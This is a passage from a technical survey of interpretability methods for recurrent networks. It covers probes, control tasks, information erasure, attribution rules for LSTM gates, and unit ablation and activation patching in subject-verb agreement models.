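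For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 across the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. Lees and colleagues say this means the probe describes 84% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, about 71%. When they fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, the penalty on its weights pushed every weight to zero. A probe can therefore miss a property that the states encode if that property is rare in the probe's training data.

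The linear probe for soil moisture captured its rises and falls but not each catchment's average. A probe with two hidden layers predicted the averages much better, which Lees and colleagues take as evidence that the cell state contains them. However, the LSTM receives each catchment's fixed attributes with every day's input, so its state may instead identify the catchment, and a flexible probe could then memorise that catchment's average.

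More recent work has not settled how closely these states correspond to physical quantities. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) reports that the representations hydrological networks learn are only partially interpretable in physical terms. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) instead studies a network whose cells represent stored water by design, in a snow-dominated watershed. Its stores correlate at up to 0.8 with soil moisture data from the SMAP satellite, but less strongly with snow. In one version, the fast store matched surface moisture best and the slow store matched root-zone moisture best. In another, both matched root-zone moisture better, so a built-in store doesn't always learn the role its name suggests.

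A probe can also stop working when the states change. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) fits a linear probe that predicts soil moisture measured at ground stations from the states of models receiving new observations. When the models run for ten days without new observations, one model's states drift away from those the probe was fitted on, and the correlation between predicted and measured soil moisture averages 0.59.

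### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, *cat* might always be label 17 and *ran* label 3. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

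On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's gain was mostly in memorising. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, it still scored 97.2% on tagging, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

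The two probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often mistook singular names ending in *s*, such as *Systems* in a company name, for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "name" and "ends like a plural" separately and combined them itself. A probe for whether a subject is singular or plural could go wrong in the same way, and its output would then show an inference computed by the probe rather than by the network.

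Selectivity can also change how the layers of a network compare. The control scores below follow from the other two columns:

| State, with a linear probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe trained on the second layer's states is barely more accurate than one trained on the states of an untrained network. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must rely more on features the network learned in training.

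*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high control score isn't always due to the probe. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which the state usually contains. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, and the ELMo table illustrates it, with control scores that differ by ten points even though every row uses the same probe.

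A control also has to account for the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models at different positions in a chain of reasoning. Position alone partly predicts the label, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control. A probe for subject number is more likely to rely on memorised words, and a probe for soil moisture on the season or the catchment.

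### Finding and correcting a lost subject number

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) also used their probes to change the network's states. They studied the two-layer language model of Gulordava and colleagues, which Chien and colleagues later tested, and trained separate probes on the cell state, the hidden state and each gate to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural.

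Averaged over the words of the test sentences, the probe on the second layer's cell state was the most accurate. It was right 91% of the time on sentences where the model later preferred the correct verb, and 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. Probes on the second layer's gates were right 86% to 87% of the time on the first group, which is unsurprising because the gates depend on the previous hidden state.

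To find where the failures begin, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each time step, using sentences with five words between subject and verb and a misleading noun three words after the subject. In sentences that the model later got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before the misleading noun had appeared. After that noun, their accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the state now held the misleading noun's number. Giulianelli and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a loss of all information about number, but a state with no such information would give an accuracy of about 50%.

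They then corrected the states right after the subject. For a logistic probe, one such correction is

$$s \leftarrow s + 0.5\,(y - p)\,w,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. Suppose the verb should be plural, the probe gives $p = 0.3$, and the squared weights add up to 4. The correction adds $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 4 = 1.4$ to the input of $\sigma$, and $p$ rises to 0.63. Giulianelli and colleagues corrected $c$ and $h$ in both layers this way and let the model read on.

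In *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*, the model originally scored the incorrect *suggest* at -5.70, slightly above the correct *suggests* at -5.75. The correction lowered *suggest* to -6.44 and raised *suggests* to -5.69, so it worked mainly by making the wrong verb less likely. Predictions for the words between *estimate* and the verb barely changed. The probes on the gates also became more accurate at later steps, although the correction had not changed the gates directly.

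On the agreement test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense versions with random words in the same grammatical roles. The first gain is only three sentences, from 32 to 35 correct out of 41. The nonsense versions are better evidence, with a rise from 261 to 279 correct out of 369, though they aren't independent because each original sentence supplies nine of them.

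The correction shows that the direction the probe found can influence the choice of verb many words later. The evidence would be stronger with tests that push the state by the same amount in a random direction or towards the wrong grammatical number. The correction doesn't improve the model's ability to process sentences, because it requires the right answer as input.

An LSTM can make errors even when its states contain the relevant information. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) probed an LSTM that restores missing suffixes in Basque, and found that its states contained most of the required information when it chose the wrong suffix. However, the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have learned to compute some of that information rather than reading it directly from the states.

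### Erasing what the probe finds

Correcting a state shows that the network can respond to a piece of information. To find out whether it normally depends on that information, a researcher can remove it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides.

They trained a linear probe and then removed the direction it used from every state:

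$$s' = s - \frac{w \cdot s}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

Since $w \cdot s'$ is always 0, that probe can no longer separate the states. Another probe may still decode the property from a different direction, so they trained a new one, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. This method is called iterative nullspace projection.

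Removing any directions may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random ones. Word prediction started at about 94%, and the results were as follows, all in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
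| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes easily found where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did no harm. BERT's final layer evidently did not need it, although earlier layers may have used it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, but six is a small sample.

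In another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations. The removal for grammatical relations, which took out 738 directions from 768-dimensional states, had therefore also destroyed other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests. In two of them, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property, so the original method gave no evidence of use. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the average state for that label. The other method, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), uses a single calculation to remove everything a linear probe could use. Both methods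 passed the check against random directions in all three tests.

The gentler methods also gave smaller effects. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection and to 71.0% with LEACE, compared with a drop to 12.3% in the original study. BERT therefore relies on parts of speech, but much less than the first results suggested.

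If a researcher erased number from an LSTM's $c$ alone, $h$ might still contain it and write it back into the cell at the next step, so the erasure would have to cover both vectors in every layer. Even then, the $\tanh$ between them can make a property linearly decodable again. Suppose a cell always holds 1 after a singular subject, and holds 0 or 2 equally often after a plural one. Both averages are 1, so a linear regression on $c$ cannot detect number. After the $\tanh$, the averages are 0.76 and 0.48, so a linear regression on $h$ can detect it as soon as the output gate opens.

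## Attribution: dividing an output among earlier inputs

The difficulty of dividing credit among earlier inputs already appears with one cell and two steps. Suppose the cell starts empty. At the first step $i_1 = 0.8$ and $g_1 = 1$, so the cell holds 0.8. At the second step $f_2 = 0.9$, $i_2 = 0.5$ and $g_2 = -0.4$, which gives

$$c_2 = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.72 - 0.20 = 0.52.$$

The first input may have helped to set $f_2$, $i_2$ and $g_2$, which all depend on $h_1$. Its contribution may therefore differ from the obvious 0.72, and the second input's from -0.20. Suppose that without the first input, $i_2$ would have been 0.9 instead of 0.5. The cell would then hold -0.36, so removing the first input lowers the result by 0.88. Of this, 0.16 comes from the first input partly closing the input gate, which made a negative write smaller.

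Suppose also that the second input raised $f_2$ from 0.8 to 0.9. Without the second input the cell would hold 0.64, so by the same test its contribution is -0.12. The two contributions add up to 0.76, but the cell holds 0.52. The sum is 0.24 too high because both contributions include the same two interactions, of 0.16 and 0.08. Attribution methods for LSTMs differ mainly in how they assign such interactions.

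### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed a method called contextual decomposition. The researcher picks a word or phrase, and the method splits both states at every step into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t.$$

The $\beta$ parts hold what comes from the phrase alone. The $\gamma$ parts hold everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words.

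To update the two parts, the method first splits each forget gate, input gate and candidate among the terms that feed into it: the current input, the two parts of the previous hidden state, and the bias. The squashing functions make this awkward, because a term adds less when the others have already pushed the function into its flat region. The method therefore adds the terms in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. For two terms inside a $\tanh$, the first term's share is

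$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

If $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = 1$, the shares are about 0.60 and 0.40, and they add up to $\tanh(3)$, or about 0.995. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first in the order.

Next, the method multiplies out $f_t c_{t-1}$ and $i_t g_t$. A product goes to $\beta^c_t$ if both its factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. All other products go to $\gamma^c_t$. The method then splits $\tanh(c_t)$ as before and multiplies both parts by the whole output gate, since splitting that gate as well brought no improvement. At the end of the sequence, applying the output weights to $\beta$ gives the phrase's score.

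In the two-step example, suppose the biases alone would set $f_2$ to 0.8 and $i_2$ to 0.9, and the candidates have no bias. Contextual decomposition then gives the first input 0.64 and the second -0.36. It assigns the 0.24 from interactions to neither input alone, and counts it only when the researcher scores the two inputs together as a phrase.

This makes the method useful for studying negation. Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative, with 87.2% accuracy. They then searched the training set for short negated phrases such as *isn't a bad film*. They calculated the interaction in each by subtracting the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates from the score of the whole phrase. If the whole scored 1, *isn't* scored -0.5 and *a bad film* scored -2, the interaction would be 3.5.

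Interactions that turned a negative phrase positive separated clearly from those that turned a positive phrase negative, and both were large compared with interactions in other short phrases. Leave-one-out, which replaces a word vector with zeros and measures the change, gave distributions for the two groups that overlapped around zero. The result is good evidence that the network combines negation with sentiment instead of adding up word scores, but it doesn't identify the units or gates that do this.

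Murdoch and colleagues also looked for reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74 at separating positive from negative phrases, a gradient method 0.61 and leave-one-out 0.58. This test favours contextual decomposition, because the labels describe a phrase by itself and $\beta$ leaves out interactions with the rest of the review. In *used to be my favorite*, contextual decomposition scores *my favorite* as strongly positive. The words are positive in isolation, but in this sentence they may well have made the network's prediction more negative.

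*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) builds on the method but describes it as only an approximation of a word's effect, and lists how it divides credit for interactions as a source of error.

### Singular and masculine as defaults

A method that leaves out every interaction misses an important part of number agreement. The subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between help determine when the stored number should take effect. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) therefore lets the researcher choose which interactions to count. In its main version, a phrase keeps the credit for its own value when other words set the gate that acts on it, but gets no credit for setting a gate that acts on a value from other words. In the two-step example, this returns the shares to 0.72 and -0.20.

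They applied the method to the language model of Gulordava and colleagues, the one that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed. The main test sentences had the form *The boys near the car greet*. Jumelet and colleagues compared the scores of the singular and plural verbs using the full model, using only the subject's contribution, and using only the contribution of the biases and the starting state. In the last column, they kept the subject's contribution but left out its interactions with the biases. The table shows how often the correct verb scored higher, in percent:

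| Subject and intervening noun | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without bias interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural, none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

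The biases alone nearly always favour a singular verb, but a plural subject is enough on its own to produce a plural one. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the singular and needs explicit evidence to choose a plural verb. Word frequency can't explain this default, because the plural verbs in the test were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. The output layer's bias also favours the plural on average, so the default must come from the LSTM layers. The ablation results in the next section fit this account.

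Without the output layer's bias, the subject's contribution in the last column still favours the singular verb in 83.5% to 88.7% of sentences with singular subjects. The network therefore uses the number of a singular noun as well as a default.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. When Jumelet and colleagues put the bias first in every order, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, the last column fell to between 7.7% and 14.8% for singular subjects, but the biases-only column still favoured the singular at least as strongly. The direction of the default is therefore much better established than its strength.

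Jumelet and colleagues also tested pronouns, using sentences such as *The father likes the woman, because he/she*, with 500 sentences for each combination of genders. The full model preferred *he* in every sentence with two men and in 1.2% of sentences with two women. They then replaced the nouns for people with gender-stereotyped job titles, such as nurse or housekeeper. Even when both jobs were stereotypically female, the model preferred *he* in 84.6% of sentences.

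The biases' contribution favoured *he* in every sentence with unambiguous genders. Without the output layer's bias, it still favoured *he* in at least 92.2% of the sentences in each group. Frequency is a plausible cause here, since *he* was nearly four times as common as *she* in the training text. A second language model gave similar results, but two models are too few to show how LSTMs generally acquire a default.

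### Relevance propagation and the gates

Contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass for each word or phrase it scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output score as relevance and distributes it back to all the inputs in a single backward pass. At a weighted sum, each term receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. For example, if terms of 3 and -1 add up to 2, a relevance of 2 is split into 3 and -1. The inputs' relevances add up to the output score, except for what the biases and a small stabilising constant absorb.

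There is no obvious way to divide relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies, as in $i_t g_t$. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared several rules. One gives all the relevance to the signal, another splits it equally, and a third divides it in proportion to the values of the gate and signal. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) treats the output gate as a fixed multiplier that receives no relevance, as in the first rule.

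The usual argument for assigning all the credit to the signal and none to the gate is that gates control information but don't carry it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) adds a mathematical argument. A standard way to divide a function's value among its inputs is to find the nearest point where the function is zero and measure how far each input is from its value there. The product $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$ is zero only when $z_s = 0$, because $\sigma$ never reaches 0. The nearest such point has the same $z_g$, so the gate receives no credit.

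If candidate values depend only on the current input, this rule weights past writes the same way the unrolled sum does, and it also misses the effects that inputs have by opening or closing a gate.

Arras, Osman and colleagues tested the rules on single-unit LSTMs trained to add or subtract two numbers placed at random positions among irrelevant ones. They trained 50 networks for each task. Each number's relevance should rise with the number, except in subtraction, where the second number's relevance should fall as the number rises.

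They compared relevance propagation with contextual decomposition, occlusion (setting an input to zero) and gradient times input. The last method multiplies an input's value by the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in that input. On addition, the three comparison methods and the signal-takes-all rule were nearly perfect. Subtraction was harder because the network has to use its gates to treat the first number differently from the second.

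The next table gives the results for subtraction, where the correct correlations are 1 and -1. Its last column comes from a separate test on film reviews. Arras, Osman and colleagues deleted the one to three most relevant words from correctly classified sentences and measured the loss of accuracy. They scaled this loss so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting words chosen by how much their occlusion changes the predicted probability scores 100.

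| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Relevance on the two numbers | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, signal takes all | 0.985 | -0.993 | 99.3% | 97 |
| Relevance, half to the gate | 0.077 | -0.289 | 42.3% | -3 |
| Relevance, in proportion | 0.031 | -0.084 | 15.0% | 15 |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | -0.988 | 98.3% | 66 |
| Occlusion (change in score) | 0.990 | -0.690 | 25.4% | 96 |
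| Contextual decomposition | -0.259 | -0.500 | 49.4% | 92 |

Occlusion probably fails at subtraction because the networks were never trained on sequences with only one relevant number. Arras, Osman and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make the averaged shares in contextual decomposition inaccurate. Both methods do well on the word deletion test, but deleting words is so similar to occlusion that a high score is only weak evidence that occlusion's attributions are accurate.

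*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* gives two reasons for caution about the signal-takes-all rule, even though the rule looks clearly better than the alternatives. The rule's results on arithmetic get worse when the LSTM has more cells, perhaps because the network then stores numbers through its gates as well. The rule also misses a necessary event in a small game, where the player must pick up a moneybag before coins earn a reward. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the final reward in this game. The network stored the moneybag pickup in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter.

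The signal-takes-all rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, although the coins would have been worthless without it. The half and proportional rules assigned some relevance to the moneybag, but they failed at subtraction. So the right rule depends on how a particular network uses its gates, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

Subject-verb agreement provides another test, because the subject should be the most relevant word when a network predicts the verb's number. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) used this test, and relevance propagation with the signal-takes-all rule was one of the two best methods. But if the network predicts singular by default, the subject may contribute little to a singular prediction, and a faithful attribution would then fail the test.

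### Fading gradients

In long sequences, the forget gates shrink gradients along the direct path through a cell, just as they shrink old writes. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that this makes gradient maps favour recent inputs.

Their derivation overstates how much the gradient has to fade. It multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the $\tanh$ at every step, but the direct path passes through them only once, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 61% of the gradient remains after 50 steps, before that final multiplication. If an output gate of 0.5 applied at every step, practically none would remain.

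Ismail and colleagues tested the claim on sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. The data were random noise, except for a box of features and steps to which they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then compared each gradient map with the data, using an overlap score between 0 and 1:

| Network | Early box: accuracy, overlap | Middle box: accuracy, overlap | Late box: accuracy, overlap |
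|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The early box doesn't test attribution, because the LSTM's accuracy was close to chance and there were no important inputs for the map to find. The useful evidence comes from the middle box, where the LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly and so must have used the box, but its map highlighted only the last few steps. The overlap score is crude. It compares sizes as well as positions, so a map with small values in the right place scores lower.

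As a remedy, Ismail and colleagues propose input-cell attention, which feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at every step. This gives the gradient a short route back to early inputs, and the resulting maps recover the boxes. But adding attention creates a different network that may solve the task differently, so its maps do not explain the original LSTM.

A brain-scan experiment partly answers this objection. Ismail and colleagues trained both networks to tell which task a person in a scanner was performing. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 2% when they removed the 10% of inputs ranked highest by its own map, and by 6% when they removed the 10% ranked highest by the other network's map. The other network's map was therefore a better guide to what the LSTM relied on.

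In another version of the scanning test, each recording ended with a rest period, which contained no usable information about the task. More than 70% of the LSTM's highest-ranked inputs came from this period. The gradient may still have been correct as a measure of sensitivity, though not of contribution, because a network can be sensitive to changes in its latest inputs even if the values it actually received had no influence on its answer.

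### Time series with known answers

A year later, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, testing ten attribution methods on four kinds of network, including LSTMs with and without input-cell attention, across 70 synthetic datasets. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, which avoids the problem with the early box. They masked inputs by replacing them with new values from the original noise distribution, so the masked sequences still resembled the training data.

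For the ordinary LSTM, masking the inputs that any of the attribution methods ranked highest had about the same effect as masking inputs ranked at random. Across the networks, the methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature in those steps as important. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked inputs caused the steepest drops in accuracy when masked were the worst at locating the informative inputs, so a large drop was a poor guide to how well a method worked.

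Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and features separately. It masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. It then masks one feature at a time within the steps that matter most. An input's final score is its time step's score multiplied by its feature's score.

With plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied. Example maps improved for the other networks too, except with a method that adds noise to the gradients. The gain is modest for the extra computation, since a sequence with 50 steps and 50 features can require up to 2,550 extra maps.

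Recent work has focused on the altered inputs that attribution methods create to compute their scores. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient as the input moves from a baseline, often zero, to its real value. *TIMING* (2025) points out that this scales all time steps together, so a rise followed by a fall keeps its shape throughout, and the method never tests the effect of breaking the pattern. It proposes keeping some segments of the sequence at their original values while scaling the rest. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measures how far altered sequences shift from real data and reports a smaller shift for its own method than for conventional masking. A smaller shift reduces one source of error but doesn't determine how to divide the effect of an interaction among the inputs involved.

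Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, notes that researchers still build new synthetic data for each study, and offers a shared package that records where the informative features are. Shared data would make scores easier to compare, but a network does not always use the signal at every recorded location. A network that uses only the first five steps of a 20-step box can classify every sequence correctly, and an accurate attribution map of that network would leave out the other 15 steps.

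## Ablating units and swapping states in trained networks

Ablation and patching are more direct tests than attribution of whether later steps depend on an internal value. The meaning of the result depends on which value the researcher changes, what replaces it, and how many steps the change lasts.

### Hidden value or cell value, once or throughout

Setting a unit's hidden value $h$ to 0 at every step stops the unit from passing information to the rest of the network, though its cell may still store information. Setting the cell value $c$ to 0 after every update has the same effect on the rest of the network, since $h = o\tanh(0) = 0$. A test of memory alone must leave the unit able to respond to the current word. One way is to set $c$ to 0 just before each update, so that the updated cell holds only the new write, $i_t g_t$.

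Changing a unit's value at a single step can show when that value matters. Suppose a unit stores "plural" at *keys* in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. If a researcher sets the unit's output $h$ to 0 only at *to*, its cell state $c$ keeps the stored value, and the unit can still output it before the verb. If the researcher sets $c$ to 0 at *to*, the unit loses the value, although other units that also encode the subject's grammatical number could restore it.

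The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the unit's own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages over many inputs, random noise and values from another run. Zero is often not neutral. Suppose a unit's hidden value is -0.96 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. Setting it to 0 gives the rest of the network the plural value in every sentence, so performance drops only on sentences with singular subjects. Using the average, -0.48, could lower performance on both kinds. If another unit's hidden value always stays between 0.6 and 0.9, zero is outside the range that the later layers received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone.

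### Replacing one state but not the other

Patching takes replacement values from a second run, so each one is a value the network itself produced. The run that supplies the value is called the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as two names for this operation, but notes that some authors also count ablation as patching.

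An LSTM has a hidden state and a cell state, and patching only one can give misleading results. Suppose a unit's cell holds 2 after *The keys to* and -2 after *The key to*, with an output gate of 0.5 in both runs. Its hidden value is 0.482 in the plural run and -0.482 in the singular one. A researcher copies the singular hidden value into the plural run but leaves the cell unchanged. If the next forget gate is 0.98 and the input gate is closed, the cell holds 1.96 at the next word. With the same output gate, the hidden value is 0.481, so the plural content has returned after one word.

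The patch can still have a lasting effect, because the gates at the next step depend on the previous hidden state. Suppose the forget gate's input was 4 in the original run, and the unit's own hidden value feeds into it with a weight of 3. The patch lowers that input by $3 \times 0.964$, to about 1.1, and the gate falls from 0.98 to 0.75. The cell now holds 1.50, and this loss persists after the hidden value has recovered. The patched hidden value can change the gates and candidates of other units in the same way. Someone who patched only $h$ and saw no change in the verb could wrongly conclude that the unit does not carry grammatical number.

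Replacing $c$ after the layer has computed $h$ leaves the prediction at that step unchanged, and the new content appears one step later. To transfer everything a unit holds at a given moment, the researcher has to replace both $c$ and $h$.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that patching a whole internal state may transfer several properties at once. If the donor sentence begins *The letter from* and the recipient *The keys to*, the swap transfers the identities of the noun and preposition as well as the noun's number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends using input pairs that differ in a controlled way and running control patches with unrelated states.

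Researchers often express the size of the effect as a share of the difference between the two runs:

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}$$

For example, $s$ could be the score of *are* minus the score of *is*. If $s$ is 2 in the recipient, -2 in the donor and -1 after the patch, the effect is 0.75. The effect exceeds 1 if the patch moves $s$ past the donor's value, and it is negative if the patch moves $s$ away from that value.

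### Two number units in an English model

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated the 1,300 units in Gulordava and colleagues' English model one at a time. They set each unit's activation to 0 and tested the model on number agreement.

They used test sentences from Linzen and colleagues and also wrote their own. Each of seven tasks had one fixed sentence structure, as in *the boy near the car greets the guy*, which they filled from short lists of nouns, verbs and other words. They varied whether the subject and any other noun before the verb were singular or plural, with 600 sentences for each combination.

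Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the harder sentences. Both are in the second layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "under 10" means that accuracy fell by less than 10:

| Words before the verb | Subject, other noun | Full model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the boy openly and deliberately* | Singular, none | 98.7 | under 10 | 82 |
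| *the boys openly and deliberately* | Plural, none | 99.3 | 79.2 | under 10 |
| *the boys near Pat* | Plural, singular | 68.9 | 39.9 | under 10 |
| *the boy near the car* | Singular, singular | 99.2 | under 10 | under 10 |
| *the boy near the cars* | Singular, plural | 87.2 | under 10 | 54.2 |
| *the boys near the car* | Plural, singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | under 10 |
| *the boys near the cars* | Plural, plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | under 10 |
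| *the boy near the cars kindly* | Singular, plural | 91.2 | under 10 | 54.0 |
| *the boys near the car kindly* | Plural, singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | under 10 |
| Linzen and colleagues' sentences | Mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | under 10 |

Removing unit 776 hurts performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurts it only on those with singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. They replicated the main findings in models with other random starting weights and other settings.

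The last row shows how an average can hide an effect. Removing the singular unit, 988, barely changes accuracy on the mixed sentences but lowers it by 33 points when a singular subject precedes a plural noun. If such sentences made up 15% of a test set and the unit had no effect on the rest, average accuracy would fall by only 5 points. A search that used only the mixed set would probably have missed this unit.

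### From the subject to the verb

Ablation shows that the network needs something from these units, but not what they store. Lakretz and colleagues went on to record the units' gates and cells in sentences with an intervening noun. In *the boy near the cars greets*, the singular unit does roughly the following:

1. At *boy*, the forget gate drops and clears the cell. The input gate opens, and the unit writes a negative value.
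2. At *near the cars*, the forget gate stays high and the input gate stays low, so the plural noun cannot overwrite the stored value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the value reaches the output layer.

When the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays shut at the subject. The plural unit works the same way, with singular and plural swapped. This is close to the simplest mechanism one might guess from the equations, except that the input gate does not close completely at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as *car keys*, where the second noun determines the number. The delay carries little risk because a misleading noun rarely comes directly after the subject.

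The weights from the two units to the output layer are consistent with this. Before the verb, the singular unit's cell is below -1 if the subject is singular, so its hidden value is negative and a negative weight raises a verb's score. For all the verbs in the test sentences, the weights to singular and plural forms fall into two separate groups with the appropriate signs. For example, a hidden value of -0.8 with weights of -1.5 to *greets* and 1 to *greet* would add 1.2 to the score of *greets* and subtract 0.8 from the score of *greet*. Lakretz and colleagues found no such separation in the weights of two arbitrary units they checked for comparison.

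The one-sided code may also explain why the ablation results differ so clearly between singular and plural subjects. After a plural subject, the singular unit's cell should already be close to 0, so setting the unit to 0 changes little. Replacing its value with an average would have introduced a weak singular signal into plural sentences and might have harmed performance on them too.

### What controls the gates

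The number units need a signal that the verb hasn't arrived yet. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that follow sentence structure by fitting a regression to predict syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a word, from the hidden state. In *Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing*, the depth is 6 at *teachers* and drops to 2 at *are*. Since depth tends to rise with position, they sampled words so that the two were unrelated. The regression explained about 85% of the variance on test sentences and gave a few units exceptionally large weights.

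Removing these syntax units together reduced agreement accuracy in sentences with intervening nouns, compared with removing 1,000 random sets of the same size. The reduction was significant in the mixed sentences and in three of the four tests with a misleading noun, and just missed significance in the fourth ($p = 0.052$). Random sets control for the general harm of removing several units, but they are a lenient control if the syntax units are more active than most, because removing more active units would disturb the network more regardless of what they represent.

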